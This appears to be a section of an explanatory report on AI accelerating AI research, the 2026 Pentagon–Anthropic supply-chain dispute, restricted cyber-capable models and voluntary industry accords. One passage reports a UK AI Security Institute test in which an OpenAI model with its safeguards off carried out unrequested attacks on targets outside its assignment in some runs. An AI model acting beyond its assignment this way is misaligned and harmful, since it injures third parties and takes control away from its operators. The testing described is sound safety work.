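The argument for a lasting lead depends on whether AI can speed up its own development. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, it arrives in one and a half times the time, and progress slows even though research is faster.

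AI companies report that their own models now help a great deal with building AI. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its systems in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic chose the definition of "leads" and used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", though people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

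Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes 40% of a researcher's time, a tool that did it instantly would raise the researcher's output by at most two thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). Choosing questions and judging results may be harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

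If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, the best models should be improving at an increasing rate. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. That is faster than before 2024, but the pace has been roughly steady since, even though AI came to write most of the code at one leading company during that time. This is only moderate evidence against a strong effect so far, because an index of test scores may not reveal a gradual acceleration, and companies may be using better models than they release.

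If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company with the most chips would benefit most, because it could run the most automated researchers. Followers could still copy published models, but the leader could keep its best models for its own research.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Armies and police forces still need people, although software such as China's facial recognition has let each officer watch more of the public. The clearest dispute over military dependence on AI began in the United States. Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

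The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it thought current models were too unreliable to control. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a risk to the military's supply chain. As a result, defence contractors could lose business for using Claude.

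Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Harris and Cho give the sequence of events in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 27 August a judge in California permanently blocked one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon may still remove Claude from its own systems.

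The appeals court's reasoning is especially relevant to whether AI frees rulers from people who might refuse orders. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The government argued that such a refusal during a battle could cost lives. The court found this concern reasonable, though nobody had shown that the company meant harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

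AI thus let a new group of people refuse the Pentagon, namely the managers and engineers of its supplier. Their refusal had limited force because the Pentagon had other suppliers. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to provide AI for its classified systems. The strikers at Flint in 1936 could stop production because General Motors could not easily replace them. A company that sets limits alone has less leverage than the whole industry would have by setting the same limits.

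The government's power over Anthropic also had limits. The company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the $47 billion in annual revenue it claimed in May. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion. But in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

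A separate order in June showed how quickly a government can cut off access to a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company responded by switching them off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. The government could not have cut off access to an open model that people had already downloaded. Closed models are therefore easier to appropriate, as stored grain is easier to seize than cassava in the ground.

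Seventeen former security officials have asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Congress has done little to settle what the military may do with AI, and an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations complains that "some men in a room" are setting the terms.

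### Restricted models and voluntary promises

Private companies also decide who may use AI's most dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, to only about 50 partners. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of risk in computer security. OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced computer security requests, and kept the full abilities for a small group of testers.

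OpenAI made the classification itself, but outside tests support some concern. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. Restricting such a model may prevent serious harm, but it also gives a company and its chosen partners a capability that their rivals lack, at least until someone copies it.

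On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. The auditors could expose careless practices if they get real access, but the accord does not change the companies' control over their models.

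The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The American government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel resembles the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which helped them communicate in a crisis but did not limit their weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supported some kind of slowdown, but in October neither government seemed willing to pursue one, according to El Financiero.
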